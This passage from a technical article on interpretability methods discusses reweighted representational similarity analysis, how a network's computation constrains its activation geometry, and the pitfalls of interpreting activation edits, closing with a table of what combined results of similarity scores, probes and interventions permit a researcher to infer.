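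Chrupała and colleagues recommend always testing an untrained copy of the model and using more than one method. For language models, an untrained copy is a useful addition to static word vectors because it shows what the architecture and the spelling of the input contribute.

### Letting RSA choose its dimensions

Reweighted RSA tries to combine the strengths of both methods. It gives each dimension k a weight w_k of at least zero and computes the distance between items i and j as

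D_ij = Σ w_k (x_ik − x_jk)²

The researcher chooses the weights that bring these distances closest to the reference distances, usually by least squares, and then computes the similarity score on other items. In the example with a 5% share, giving the structured dimensions 100 times the weight of the others would raise the correlation from 0.05 to 0.98.

Fitting the weights requires more data, because some words must be held out for testing. With 30 colour words, a researcher might fit the weights on 15 and test them on the other 15. Each half has 105 pairs, and the 225 pairs with one word from each half go unused. With 768 weights and only 105 distances, the fit can easily capture noise. Holding out pairs instead of words doesn't help, because both words in a held-out pair would also appear in pairs used for fitting.

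Giving each dimension its own weight also makes the result depend on the choice of dimensions. Ordinary RSA gives the same result however one rotates the activations, but separate weights work only if the structure lines up with individual dimensions. One remedy is to weight principal components estimated from a large sample of other text. Another is to learn a full matrix that can stretch the space in any direction, but for 768 dimensions this matrix has 295,296 free values. With a full matrix, the method is a probe that predicts distances instead of coordinates, and it needs the same controls as other probes, including shuffled references and an untrained model.

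Chrupała and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. In some of their global tests, they learned the weights for each moment of an utterance that maximised the RSA score. The results were more erratic than those from a plain average, although the learned part was small.

An ordinary score describes distances in the activation as a whole, while a reweighted score describes distances that a later layer could extract with suitable weights. It is best to report both. If the score on held-out items rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after reweighting, the structure was present but took up little of the variance. If it stays at 0.2 and the same procedure can recover a planted structure, the low score is probably not due to the structure's small share of the variance.

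### Does what a network computes determine its distances?

Even a model that uses a structure perfectly may have some freedom in how it arranges its activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom there is in the simplest case, a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. The first layer turns an input x into the hidden activation W₁x, and the second turns this into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

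(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The new network gives the same output for every input, but its hidden activations are QW₁x. The distances between these activations stay the same if Q only rotates them, but change if Q stretches some directions more than others. For example, suppose Q multiplies activations by 10 along the directions that carry a structure, and the corresponding weights in the next layer are 10 times smaller. The structure's variance would grow 100-fold, so a 5% share of the total variance would become 84%. Under the assumptions of the variance-share formula, RSA would rise from 0.05 to 0.98 even though the network's outputs would not change.

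Whether training can produce any of these arrangements depends on what it favours besides solving the task. If the network only has to solve the task, almost any set of similarities is possible. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this by arranging the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The training data determine the similarities uniquely if the network also minimises the size of its weights, or the size of its hidden activations and output weights together.

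In one example, networks learned the positions of items in a hierarchy. Networks that minimised hidden activations and output weights had representational similarities that reflected the hierarchy, while those that minimised the weights of both layers had similarities that also reflected properties of the inputs. Even two efficient networks that compute the same function can therefore have an imperfect RSA score with each other.

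Braun and colleagues also asked what might push a network towards arrangements that reflect its task. A network needs such arrangements to tolerate noise in its weights, because that noise does more damage when activations and output weights are large. It does not need them to perform well on new data or to tolerate noise in its inputs. Training methods that keep weights small could also favour these arrangements, which may be why RSA finds sensible structures as often as it does. The proofs cover only linear networks, but in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers could still rearrange the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

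Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, are more optimistic about comparisons between networks. They argue that a hard task leaves few solutions for a network with no spare units. They prove that if a linear map relates the activations of two such networks in two neighbouring layers, the individual units must match as well. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little when tasks are hard enough.

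The theorem supports RSA less than it seems to. For ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, it allows each pair of matching units to differ by its own scaling factor. Unequal factors change the distances between representations, so two networks could match unit by unit and still have a low RSA score. The theorem also assumes that networks have no redundant units, which may not be true of language models, and it compares networks with each other, not with a map or a colour space.

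A similarity score can include information about the task as well as the activations. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, uses such a score to predict which data would be most useful for adapting a language model to a new task. When a model trains on an example, the change to its output weights depends on both the activation and its prediction error. Two tasks can have identical activations but require completely different weight changes because their correct answers differ. No score computed from activations alone can detect this, so Sweeney's score compares activations and errors together.

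One test kept the prompts the same and changed only the words the model had to answer with. Scores based on activations picked the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while the corrected score did so 66.7% of the time. On ordinary differences between subject areas, the corrected score was only competitive with the activation-based scores. The correction helps when tasks differ in their answers, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model uses a map would need a different correction.

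For that purpose, one could weight each direction by how strongly a small change in it affects the model's answers about location. In the two-layer network, this means comparing W₂W₁x instead of W₁x, which cancels the effect of Q. However, the resulting distances are between outputs and no longer describe the hidden layer. In a deeper model, distances weighted this way would still come from a middle layer, but they would depend on which questions the researcher chose.

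RSA can also miss differences between networks because it ignores how they divide information among units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained image networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one group of networks, an extra training goal pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

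| Comparison with ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Bertram and colleagues call RSA and CKA "decoding-based", although neither involves a trained probe. They conclude that these scores cannot show whether two networks work the same way internally. This is right, but much of it follows from the design of RSA, whose scores do not change when the activations are rotated. A colour space spread over hundreds of units can have the same distances as one confined to three. This is useful for testing whether a model has a colour space, but a disadvantage for someone who wants to know which units to change or how the network will behave on unusual inputs, though the difference on blurred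 images was small.

### When does an intervention mislead?

Interventions can also mislead. For example, an edit can push the activation outside its normal range. Units that are normally inactive can then switch on, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the structure. This problem may have affected Chen and colleagues' edits to city names.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to whether it has moved an activation outside the range of real items. Suppose a structure has 5% of the variance, spread evenly over three dimensions, and the total variance is 1. The standard deviation along each dimension is then √(0.05/3), or about 0.13. An edit of length 1 along one of these dimensions would look ordinary compared with the typical distance between activations, but it would be nearly 8 standard deviations. Researchers should therefore report the size of an edit in standard deviations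 and check where the edited activation falls among those of real items.

Replacing a whole activation with one from another text keeps the activation within the normal range, but also copies information other than location. If the activation of "Lille" replaces that of "Lyon", the model's new answers could be due to Lille's name, region or fame rather than its coordinates. Copying only the directions that encode location is more specific, but the result combines Lyon's name with Lille's coordinates, which never occur together in normal text.

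Searching for a direction can also produce a false result. Suppose one dimension varies with longitude but later layers ignore it, while another could change the country the model names but always stays at zero in normal text. A search for a direction that both tracks longitude and changes the answer may find a mixture of the two. Editing along it would change the country, even though the model doesn't normally determine the country that way. This risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction for its effect on the output, and smaller when they derive it from a probe or from average differences and then test its effect on new examples.

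A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. The edit may have missed other copies of the information or come too late to affect the answer, as in some of the Othello experiments. The probe's direction may also correlate with the one the model uses but have no effect itself. A useful first check is to replace the entire activation at the same place. If that does not change the answer, we can conclude little about the structure from the failure of a smaller edit.

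Finally, a successful edit may test only a small part of the structure. Lampinen and colleagues could flip yes-no features, which have only two states. A map needs a stricter test, such as the proposed edit that moves Lyon only halfway to Lille.

### What each combination permits

In the table, a similarity score counts as high if it beats the scores for rival references and also holds within broad groups. A probe succeeds if it predicts held-out items better than three baselines: its control task, an untrained model and static word vectors. An intervention succeeds if it stays within the normal range and changes only the answers it was predicted to change.

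| Score | Probe | Intervention | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Succeeds | Succeeds | The structure shapes much of the activation, and the model uses the edited part of it for the tested answers. |
| High | Succeeds | Fails | The structure is prominent, but there is no evidence that the model uses it at this layer and token. Other copies of the information may have hidden an effect. |
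| High | Fails | Succeeds | The model uses something related to the structure. The probe may have had too few training items, or had to predict outside its training range. |
| High | Fails | Fails | The overall distances resemble the structure, but its coordinates and use remain unproven. If the squared distances match almost perfectly, the probe probably had too few items. |
| Low | Succeeds | Succeeds | The structure probably takes up a small share of the variance, and the model uses the edited part. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature is the clearest example. |
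| Low | Succeeds | Fails | The activation contains the information, but there is no evidence that it is prominent or that the model uses it. |
| Low | Fails | Succeeds | The edited direction affects the answers, but the model may use separate features or a nonlinear code instead of the proposed structure. |
| Low | Fails | Fails | This is evidence against the structure only if the same tests can detect a planted one of modest size and a larger edit at the same place changes the answers. |
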